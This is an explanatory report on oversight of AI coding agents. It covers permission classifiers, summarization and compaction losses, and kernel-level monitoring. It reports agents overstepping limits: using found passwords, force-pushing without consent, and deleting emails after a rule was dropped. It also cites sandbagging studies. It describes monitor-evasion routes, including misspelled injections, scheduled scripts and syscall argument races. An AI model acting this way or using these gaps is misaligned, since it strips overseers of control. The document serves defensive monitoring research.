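| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one the agent takes to be helpful but that goes beyond what the user would approve, such as using a password it happened to find. The second stage removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Both stages receive the same facts about the session and differ only in their final instruction.

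A rate of 17% on 52 actions means about 9 misses. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the way Anthropic collected the actions adds further uncertainty. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

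The low false positive rate matters because auto mode is meant to run for long periods without a person. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic considers the 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action.

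### Misjudged consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly detected a dangerous action, such as deleting something or overwriting the history on a shared server (a "force-push"), but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) but hadn't mentioned overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. The classifier accepted the apparent approval without checking whether it covered everything the action would do.

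Here the classifier receives the command and the user's words and correctly identifies the command's effect, but it misjudges what those words permit. In the `git reset --hard` example, by contrast, the monitor lacks a fact about the folder that a program can look up. A longer list of files wouldn't help here, and neither would the tool results that Anthropic removes. The monitor could prompt the user, but auto mode exists to avoid such interruptions. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

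Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier has too little context about the environment.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on unclear authorization. They wrote 128 prompts for server administration and similar work in which the user's goal was clear but the exact targets, the reach or the level of risk was not. The agent made 253 changes in response, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of the dangerous ones (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the harder workload and don't see the two figures as contradictory.

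Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the file where a system kept its state. Anthropic's reason for skipping such edits works well for source code, which developers can inspect and restore, but less well for a file that controls something outside the project.

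The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks its verdicts were no better than blocking at random. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous, and ordinary requests are probably easier to judge, but people do write ambiguous requests like "clean up the old branches".

Clear limits from the user seem to help the agent as well. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compares pairs of harmless tasks that differ in whether the prompt declares what the user consents to. Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt included this declaration, but did so 17.1% of the time when it was missing.

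By October 2026, Anthropic had documented soft and hard rules for the classifier. A user's request can override a soft rule only if it directly describes the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The classifier will therefore sometimes block an action that the user wanted but described vaguely. Nothing the user writes can override a hard rule, such as the built-in one against leaking data, so the classifier no longer has to interpret consent for those actions.

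After a denial in Codex, the user can pick the denied action from a list and approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer receives this approval in its context, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Adding facts about the environment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two additions to the information the classifier uses. The classifier receives the repository's current Git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as a hard reset. Before the agent sends code to a server or opens a pull request, it also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

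These additions largely avoid the trade-off between missing and untrustworthy evidence. A harness can run its own fixed check to get the Git status, so neither the agent nor a web page writes the result. The status may contain file names that somebody chose, but a file name leaves little room for a persuasive argument.

The changes came partly from a two-week trial with Apollo Research. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, including the state of the repository, its visibility and rules for handling data. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

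Anthropic had already studied some of those attacks, so the results on a separate set that it never received are better evidence. On that set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier's miss rate there was also 12%, the new one's would be nearly 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the added facts, because Anthropic changed the rules at the same time. The 7% also doesn't replace the earlier 17%, because it was measured on synthetic, deliberately malicious attacks.

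According to Anthropic's October configuration guide, when the classifier checks a destination, it treats a repository as private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence that it is public. If the agent looks up the repository's visibility and finds that it is public, that finding is a tool result, which doesn't reach the classifier in requests that Claude Code itself sends. The user has to mention that the repository is public. This default is risky because the classifier accepts private repositories as destinations for confidential material.

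Organizations can give the classifier further facts by describing their trusted servers, storage and production systems in ordinary prose. Claude Code ignores such descriptions in a project's own settings files, because whoever wrote the project could use them to give the agent extra permissions. But the classifier does read `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for the agent that often comes with the project, so its input can still include text from outsiders.

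Some relevant facts are still missing. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. The user asked for the tests, and the command looks like ordinary preparation, so Willison can't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. Rules against running unfamiliar outside code might stop some such attacks, but they would also block a lot of normal programming. To do better, a monitor would need to know what the helper does, which the Git status doesn't show.

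### How well people do

Anthropic made auto mode the default partly because people turned out to be poor reviewers. By August, Claude Code's users were accepting 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan explains what the agent intends, which probably makes it easier to judge than a command.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that automatically allows some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff's configurations allowed every command beginning with "python".

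To compare people with the classifier directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Once per session, the software replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%.

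Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed every command alongside auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so a second reviewer of this kind adds almost nothing. The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

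Developers with their own work at stake would presumably be more careful, but the study can't show by how much. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test didn't cover the ambiguous requests on which the classifier does worst. Willison finds it entirely plausible that auto mode beats constant approval prompts, but he notes that it still let 11% of the commands through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still so large that these reservations are unlikely to reverse the result.

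Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

### Why the two companies' rates aren't comparable

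OpenAI published these figures for Auto-review in April 2026:

| Result | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|
| 99.1% approved | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved |
| 99.93% allowed | All actions in internal use, including those inside the sandbox |
| 90.3% denied | Synthetic overeager actions |
| 99.3% denied | Synthetic prompt injections that aim to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data |
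| 96.1% detected | Sessions in a hard monitoring benchmark, counted as detected if the reviewer would reject any action |

OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's cases were synthetic while Anthropic's came from real sessions, and each company decided for itself what counted as overeager. Anthropic's uncertainty interval also includes 9.7%, so the figures wouldn't establish a difference even if the test sets were alike.

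The rates of unnecessary blocking have different denominators. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved, which amounts to about 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls. Because people approve almost everything, OpenAI's reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the requests that users had approved.

The measured denial rate also depends on the choice of attacks. When Trębacz and colleagues add destructive deletions and data tampering to the prompt injection test, the share of attacks denied falls from 99.3% to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The benchmark's scoring also favors the reviewer, because rejecting any action in a session counts as a denial, even if it isn't the harmful one.

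OpenAI's safety figures don't cover harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer makes no decisions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act on them there, or could write a request that looks harmless. The sandbox seems to prevent some accidents. In July 2026, after reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that this happened most often when both the sandbox and Auto-review were off (quoted in Willison, 2026). Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people work that way.

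The nearest thing to a common test is one that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on both products, using the versions available in July 2026:

| Model and product | Attacks that succeeded with the monitor | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

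Most of the difference between the products existed without the monitors, so that difference doesn't show that one monitor is better. Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop, so this test provides very little evidence of how well its classifier works. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and its own browser connection replaced both companies' built-in ones, along with their safeguards.

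### Newer versions

Both systems have changed since these tests. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while sessions run from scripts still started with manual approval.

The classifier moved to Anthropic's servers by default on September 19, dsebastien reports. Claude Code blocks the action when the classifier's response is unusable. Certain privacy settings can also prevent the server from checking a call. Claude Code used to fall back on a built-in classifier in that case, but since November 6 it has asked the user or refused instead, according to Anthropic's change log.

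OpenAI's April test results probably describe a reviewer that most Codex users no longer have. The tests used GPT-5.4 with low reasoning, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risk and the user's intentions. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a code change in Codex that replaced the fixed model name with the label "codex-auto-review", which lets OpenAI change the model behind it. As of August 31, GPT-5.4 is no longer available in Codex to people who sign in with ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's release notes. Anthropic also mentions a new version of Auto-review released shortly before its August announcement, too late for the Trajectory Labs test. Anthropic's 17% figure likewise describes an earlier classifier, which did not yet receive the Git status.

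## What is lost when a long session is shortened before review?

An agent that works for hours can produce more text than its monitor can use. *Classifier context rot*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, notes that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than many models accept at once. Companies therefore shorten the record before review. A shorter record also costs less to process, takes people less time to read, and exposes less of a customer's session to strangers.

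Even a transcript that fits can be too long to judge well. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after the researchers added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. In one test, the detection rate fell to 5% for a model that answered without reasoning first. Running the monitor more often during the session improved detection. Repeatedly reminding it what to look for helped it catch obvious attacks but not subtle ones. Shortening a transcript can therefore improve verdicts, as it did for auto mode's classifier, if it keeps the decisive facts.

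### Four ways to shorten a record

Suppose an agent tidies 40 repositories in one session, deleting old build output and logs from each.

| Operation | What it tends to drop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating long arguments or outputs | Everything past the cut | The last names in a long list of files to delete |
| Filtering out types of event | Every event of that type, including the rare important one | The folder listing that contained an unfamiliar file |
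| Merging repeated events | Order, timing and differences between the events | The one deletion out of 40 that was outside the project |
| Summarizing in natural language | Exact values, qualifications and standing rules | The user's request to keep the logs from March |

Truncation is the most predictable way to shorten a session, but it can cause monitors to miss hazards. When Beno's monitors received only the start of very long actions, they missed about a third of the hazards.

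Filtering works well for harms that its designer expected and badly for others. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured a similar trade-off with simulated assistants that look up a customer's details and may leak another customer's data. The monitors compared two replies to the same request, generated with different data for the other customers. Monitors that compared only the field the customer had asked about caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but just 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that compared the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because harmless details vary between runs. The narrower monitors received the whole reply and ignored part of it, but a filter that removed that part would hide the same leaks.

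Merging events before analysis, as AgentSight does with operating-system events, can help or hurt depending on which details are kept. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent splits a large forbidden payment into three transfers of $3,100. A merged entry that reads "3 transfers" hides the problem, while one that gives the $9,300 total makes it easier to spot than in the original log.

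### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic uses *hierarchical summarization* to look for misuse of Claude's computer use feature, which lets the model operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described the method in February 2025:

1. A model summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and the reply to it. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the summary has a few hundred. It covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used.
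2. A model then summarizes the summaries, usually all those from one user. The resulting report breaks down the user's activity by type, analyses potential harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model assigns a level of harm. Its instructions define the levels with examples, but also tell it to flag plainly harmful activity that the examples don't cover.
4. A person reads the reports with worrying classifications. If the reviewer agrees that a report indicates a violation, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

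This method can detect harm that no single interaction reveals. A request to click a button on a website could come from a developer who is testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer can't tell which from one click, but might be able to from a report on hundreds. It can also catch harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't mentioned such purchases.

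Summaries of long, routine sessions can leave out a single consequential detail. If one of the 40 "build" folders held the only copy of a client's data, "deleted old build output from 40 repositories" would still describe almost everything the agent did. The second summary covers many such sessions, so it has even less room for the exception.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the method to study how agents change during training, and compresses each session to about 1/180 of its original length on average. The first stage reduces each session from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000. The second combines 36 of these summaries into one of 10,000 tokens, which leaves about 280 tokens per session.

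Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals. They rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. But a summary with minor omissions could still pass, and an omission that looks minor may be important. The second stage was harder to measure. Reviewers checked the interactions behind a report only if they agreed that it suggested a violation, so this check wouldn't reveal harm omitted from a report that looked harmless.

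### How the losses multiply

Suppose each of the two summarization stages keeps a decisive detail with probability 0.9, and the final judge recognizes the detail with probability 0.9 if it arrives. Overall recall, the share of harmful cases that the system catches, is then

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73**

The system misses about 27% of harmful cases, although each step fails only 10% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the three steps fail independently. If they all fail on the same details, such as ones that look routine, recall could be as high as 0.90. In the worst case, each step fails on different details and recall falls to 0.70, which is close to the result for independent failures.

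The calculation also assumes that the case depends on a single detail. If either of two independent clues is enough, the chance of catching the harm rises to about 0.93. A lone deletion may leave only one clue, but a click farm leaves hundreds, which helps explain why the method suits that kind of harm.

Published figures may cover only some stages of review. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach a person.

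Links from a summary back to the raw events can recover some of the lost detail. In the example, the detail fails to reach the judge 19% of the time. If something else in the summary leads the judge to open the right part of the record in half of those cases, recall rises from 0.73 to about 0.81. The judge needs such a lead because random checks rarely find a lone event. A sample of 10 interactions out of 300 would include it only about 3% of the time.

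*Transect* (2026), a tool for analysing long test runs of agents, stores a range of turns with each phase it describes, so a reader can find the matching part of the transcript. It also records where the software shortened the agent's context. These turn ranges are useful only while the source transcripts exist and the reader can access them.

### Monitors on full and shortened transcripts

Few studies directly compare reviews of full and shortened sessions. Yang and colleagues did so using a task in which an agent works out from emails how much the user owes her friends, then pays them. They padded the sessions with harmless searches to more than 50,000 tokens and prepared versions with and without a violation, such as a payment to the wrong person. Seven Claude models rated how suspicious each session was on a scale from 1 to 5.

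When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged full transcripts of the longest sessions, it gave harmful and harmless ones almost the same average score. Yang and colleagues then had one model extract the relevant facts into a "ledger" and another judge only the ledger. This widened the difference in average scores to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

The result probably makes shortening look more effective than it is, because the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation. These prompts gave the first model good guidance on what to look for, which a monitor of ordinary sessions often wouldn't have. For the split payments, the judge sometimes didn't identify the pattern as a problem because the ledger described it in neutral terms.

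A monitor can also read a transcript in pieces without removing anything. *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception*, a small project, tested this on 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens. In 260 of them, the agent was "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages, and the highest chunk score was used as the result. In three categories of sandbagging, chunking caught about 93%, 86% and 45% of the cases that the whole-transcript monitor had missed, and it raised no false alarms. Both methods missed all 70 cases in two other categories. Chunking also can't connect events that are far apart, which is where summaries do best.

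A summary may record that someone authorized an action but omit that nobody verified the authorization. Hu tested the effect of this omission in *Silence Is Endorsement* by giving monitors the same action and the same claim of authorization, with and without the wording that marked the claim as unverified. Without that wording, approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Hu removed the wording deliberately, so the results don't show how often summaries omit it.

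None of these studies establishes how often an ordinary summary of a real session causes a monitor to miss a dangerous action.

### Rules that disappear from the agent's context

The evidence is better on what happens when software shortens the agent's own history. As a session nears the model's length limit, the harness usually has a model summarize the work, and the agent continues from the summary. This step, called *context compaction*, can remove instructions that still apply. The agent may then break a rule that is no longer in its context, and a monitor that reads only the compacted context won't have the rule either. The agent's own log is not a safe substitute because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out, the agent writes it.

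Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue without authorizing any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had dropped the instruction to wait (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

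Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models across 1,323 episodes. The models never broke a rule while it was fully visible, but did so 30% of the time after the session was compacted. In another test, one model broke a rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back. This is good evidence that the missing rule, and not just the length of the session, caused the violations. Violations rose much more for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, than for rules the models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

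The method of shortening also mattered. Keeping only recent messages led to violations in 38% of Chen's episodes, and summarizing led to violations in 26%. Keeping the beginning and the end led to none, because the rule was at the beginning. Chen used very short summaries, so these rates are higher than they would be with longer ones.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth, even though the summarization prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Salle and colleagues couldn't tell whether the losses led to cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction.

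In a sample of 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions, 81% survived the next compaction. The summaries dropped only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the first kind from its files, but the other two may exist only in the conversation, and those are the ones a monitor is likely to need.

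Wang and colleagues report a much lower survival rate, averaging about 17% for rules they inserted into long sessions. They mostly tested smaller open-weight models, whereas Salle and colleagues used real Claude Code sessions, so a better summarizer in Claude Code may explain much of the difference.

Shortening can also fail without stopping the agent. In one training campaign described in *T1* (2026), 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of mismatched length settings, and the agents continued with a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found a milder effect. Two models had longer runs when summaries replaced their history, and the paper suggests that the summaries hid signs of failure that would have led the agents to stop.

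The most promising remedy is to store rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing rules into a list, which the harness added after each compaction. More than 90% of the rules survived, and the agent's model chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions. Chen achieved zero violations in the main test by reinserting rules word for word, which added about 47 tokens per compaction. A monitor could use the same kind of list of rules.

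However, an agent that has the rule may still break it. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule after compaction in the email test, the agent deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions.

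## What does watching the operating system add, and what can it not tell?

An agent's log or summary can leave out a file deletion, but the deletion still has to go through the operating system's kernel. A monitor that records activity there can list the files the agent changed and the addresses it connected to, whatever the agent reports. The kernel has no record of the user's request, though, so a monitor needs other information to judge an action's purpose.

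### Why system calls are a good place to observe

Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that an agent's actions lead to system calls whether it runs a shell command, edits a file or contacts an outside service. Zheng and colleagues note in their paper on AgentSight that system calls change far more slowly than agent software, so a monitor based on them needs fewer updates.

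Checks above the operating system are easier to bypass. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that a check built into one tool doesn't cover other ways to get the same effect. Monitors that read text can also fail on unusual wording. Kashyap and colleagues cite tests in which small spelling changes got malicious instructions past commercial classifiers up to 100% of the time, while the model still followed them. Changing the spelling doesn't change the kinds of system call the agent needs to carry out the instruction.

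On Linux, monitors increasingly record these events with eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches a program to a *hook*, a point in the kernel's code such as where it starts to open a file, and the program runs each time the kernel reaches that point. The program can store information between events and pass records to ordinary software for analysis. According to *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the kernel first checks each program and rejects it unless it can establish, among other things, that the program's loops are bounded and its memory accesses are valid. This makes eBPF much safer than adding ordinary code to the kernel, where a mistake can crash the machine.

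Where a monitor hooks into the kernel affects how reliable its record is. At the start of a system call, an argument such as a file name may still be in the calling program's memory, so the program can change it after the monitor reads it and before the kernel uses it. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, found that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take an argument of this kind. The hooks for Linux Security Modules (LSM), the kernel's interface for access control, run after the kernel has made its own copy, so they resist this trick much better. A program attached there can also block the operation. AgentSight attaches some of its probes to system calls, so in principle it has this weakness.

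Records can also get lost when events arrive faster than the software can store them. Houssel and colleagues tested five systems that track the origins of files and processes, using bursts of about 50,000 operations. The four that built a graph of the events lost 90% to 100% of them in most tests, while the one that only wrote out a raw stream lost none. None of the five was designed for agents, and an agent that waits for its model between actions produces fewer events, but a missing record is still weak evidence that nothing happened.

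### How AgentSight connects replies to events

AgentSight tries to supply the missing purpose by recording the agent's exchanges with its model alongside the kernel's events. It works in four steps:

1. **Capture the model traffic.** The agent and its model exchange encrypted messages. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the functions in the encryption library that send and receive data, and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption. This requires no change to the agent's code.
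2. **Capture kernel events.** Other eBPF programs record process launches, file openings, network connections and similar events. A filter inside the kernel discards events from every process except the agent and its descendants.
3. **Link the two.** AgentSight uses three signals. One is ancestry, meaning which process started which. Another is time, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply. The third is matching arguments, such as a file name, web address or command that appears in both the reply and a system call.
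4. **Analyse the result.** A second model receives the linked log with instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Suppose the model replies with the command `rm -r build *.log`. `rm` launches almost immediately with matching arguments, so AgentSight can easily link it to the reply. The reply doesn't name the forty files inside `build`, but their removal can still be linked to it because the process that removes them descends from the agent and runs within the time window. If AgentSight's probes cover removals, the second model gets both the request to tidy up and the full list of deleted files. AgentSight runs its analysis separately from the agent's work, so it can report a harmful deletion but doesn't prevent it.

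Zheng and colleagues measured the delay AgentSight adds by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight. Completion times rose by 3.4% for understanding a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project, an average of 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on similar tasks and found increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The average therefore looks sound, but the figures for individual tasks probably depend heavily on chance, since an agent's running time varies even without monitoring.

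There is less evidence on detection. In the main case, an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's documentation led it to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent a list of the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded with high confidence that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal. In another case, the second model found that a research agent was repeating the same failed search.

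These case studies show that the method can work. Zheng and colleagues don't report false negative or false positive rates, because they didn't run AgentSight on a labelled set of harmful and harmless sessions. They also don't report what was left out when merging cut the record to a fourteenth of its length.

### Do the links show causes?

According to the paper, the three signals together let AgentSight "definitively establish causal relationships" between intentions and system operations. This is too strong.

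Ancestry is the most reliable signal, because the kernel records which process started which. But it connects an event only to the agent as a whole, and a session can contain hundreds of replies. To find the reply that led to the event, AgentSight depends on timing and matching text. Suppose the agent has started a background job that writes two files per second. On average, one of those writes will fall within the half-second after any later reply, even an unrelated one. Matching arguments would correct some of these errors, but a script often changes files that the reply never named, and names like `config.json` are common. Several agents working in parallel make the problem worse, because more than one reply may come just before the same event.

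The time window can also be too short. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that schedules a malicious script to run an hour later. The system's scheduler launches the script, and AgentSight's filter discards the event because the scheduler is not a descendant of the agent. Even without the filter, the event would fall far outside the window.

Their own system, AgentLoupe, attaches the link to the data instead. It numbers each chain of exchanges with the model and attaches that number to the part of the agent that made the request. The number spreads to files the agent writes, and from there to any process that opens or runs them. In the scheduled attack, the number passed from the agent to the script and then to the process that ran the script. In a second test, AgentLoupe traced a harmful command to an instruction that an earlier session had saved in a project file.

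AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, so following the data adds more overhead than matching times does. Following the data doesn't prove causation either, because a process can open a file and ignore its contents. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how many links are wrong or missing.

### Following a file from one process to another

Cui and colleagues studied this kind of tracking on its own. Agent-Warden doesn't record the model's messages or try to infer intentions. It starts by marking the agent's process, then spreads the mark by four rules:

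- **Starting a process:** a new process inherits its parent's mark.
- **Writing:** a marked process marks any ordinary file it writes to.
- **Reading:** a process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- **Exiting:** when a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

Renaming a file doesn't remove the mark, which belongs to the kernel's record of the file and not to its name.

Suppose an agent changes `settings.json`. Later, a backup program that the agent didn't start copies the file into an archive. With 1 for marked and 0 for unmarked, the marks spread as follows:

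| Event | Agent | `settings.json` | Backup program | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent writes `settings.json` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup program reads it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup program writes the archive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The harness's log would contain at most the first write. The file links the two processes, although neither started the other and they may have run hours apart.

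Cui and colleagues write each row as a vector τ<sup>(t)</sup> and each event as a matrix C<sup>(t)</sup>, which has a 1 where the event connects two items. The next row is

**τ<sup>(t+1)</sup> = τ<sup>(t)</sup> ∨ (τ<sup>(t)</sup> ⊗ C<sup>(t)</sup>)**

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with yes-or-no values, and ∨ means "or". An item has a mark after the event if it had one before, or if the event connects it to an item that did, so the formula never removes a mark.

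This makes the method over-approximate. If the archive holds 10,000 files and the agent wrote one of them, the whole archive is marked, and so is every program that later reads any part of it. The rule for exiting processes adds more false links. Cui and colleagues included it to keep short-lived helper programs connected to the agent, but it marks the parent even if the parent never used the helper's output. Investigators of a past incident can discard irrelevant links, so they may prefer too many to too few. But a monitor that blocks actions because of a mark will stop harmless work whenever the link is false.

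In tests on two types of processor, Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain of this kind in all 120 runs and added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time. The chain was the same each time and the researchers knew it in advance, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't measure how many real or false links Agent-Warden would report in ordinary use. Agent-Warden doesn't follow data through pipes, network connections or shared memory. The marks disappear when the computer restarts, and can disappear sooner if the kernel runs short of memory.

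### Turning written rules into kernel rules

Many software projects have an instruction file for agents, with rules such as "run the tests before committing". *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind AgentSight, collected 1,361 such rules from 64 popular projects. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, and another 38% could be checked only by reading the contents of files. A monitor could enforce the other 45% from events in the operating system. Some of these, such as a ban on pushing to the main branch, concern a single event, while others depend on the order of events or on where data came from.

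Most of the rules are too vague to enforce as written, because they don't say which command runs the tests or which folder holds the "upstream" code. ActPlane therefore has an agent read the project and translate the rules. For a project in the Go programming language, the rule about tests becomes a kernel rule as follows:

1. The agent writes the rule in a small formal language. It stops `git commit` unless `go test` has finished successfully since the last change to a Go file, and includes a reason: "Run `go test` before committing."
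2. A compiler converts this into entries in a table that ActPlane's eBPF programs use.
3. During the session, these programs record changes to Go files and whether the tests succeeded.
4. If the agent tries to commit too early, the kernel stops the process, even when a script launched the commit.
5. The harness passes the reason to the model, which can run the tests and try again.

An ordinary sandbox would return only an error such as "operation not permitted". The model would then have to guess what it did wrong.

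To measure the difference, Zheng and colleagues had an agent continue from 190 prepared sessions based on 38 rules. The agent broke a rule in 114 of them and complied in 76. They counted a violation as corrected only if the agent went on to comply.

| Monitor | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sessions disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |
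| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| Data-flow rules for tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| Model that reviews tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns for tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |

ActPlane detected about the same share of violations when it gave the agent explanations (77.2%) as when it didn't (75.4%), but the agent complied after 97.7% of detections with an explanation and 31.4% without one. An uncorrected violation isn't necessarily harmful, since the kernel may have blocked the action and left the agent stuck.

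ActPlane also disrupted more compliant sessions with explanations (24%) than without them (about 1%). The paper attributes nearly all of these errors to rules that the translating agent had made too broad. The version without explanations ran on the same engine, so a badly written rule may do more damage when it comes with a persuasive explanation.

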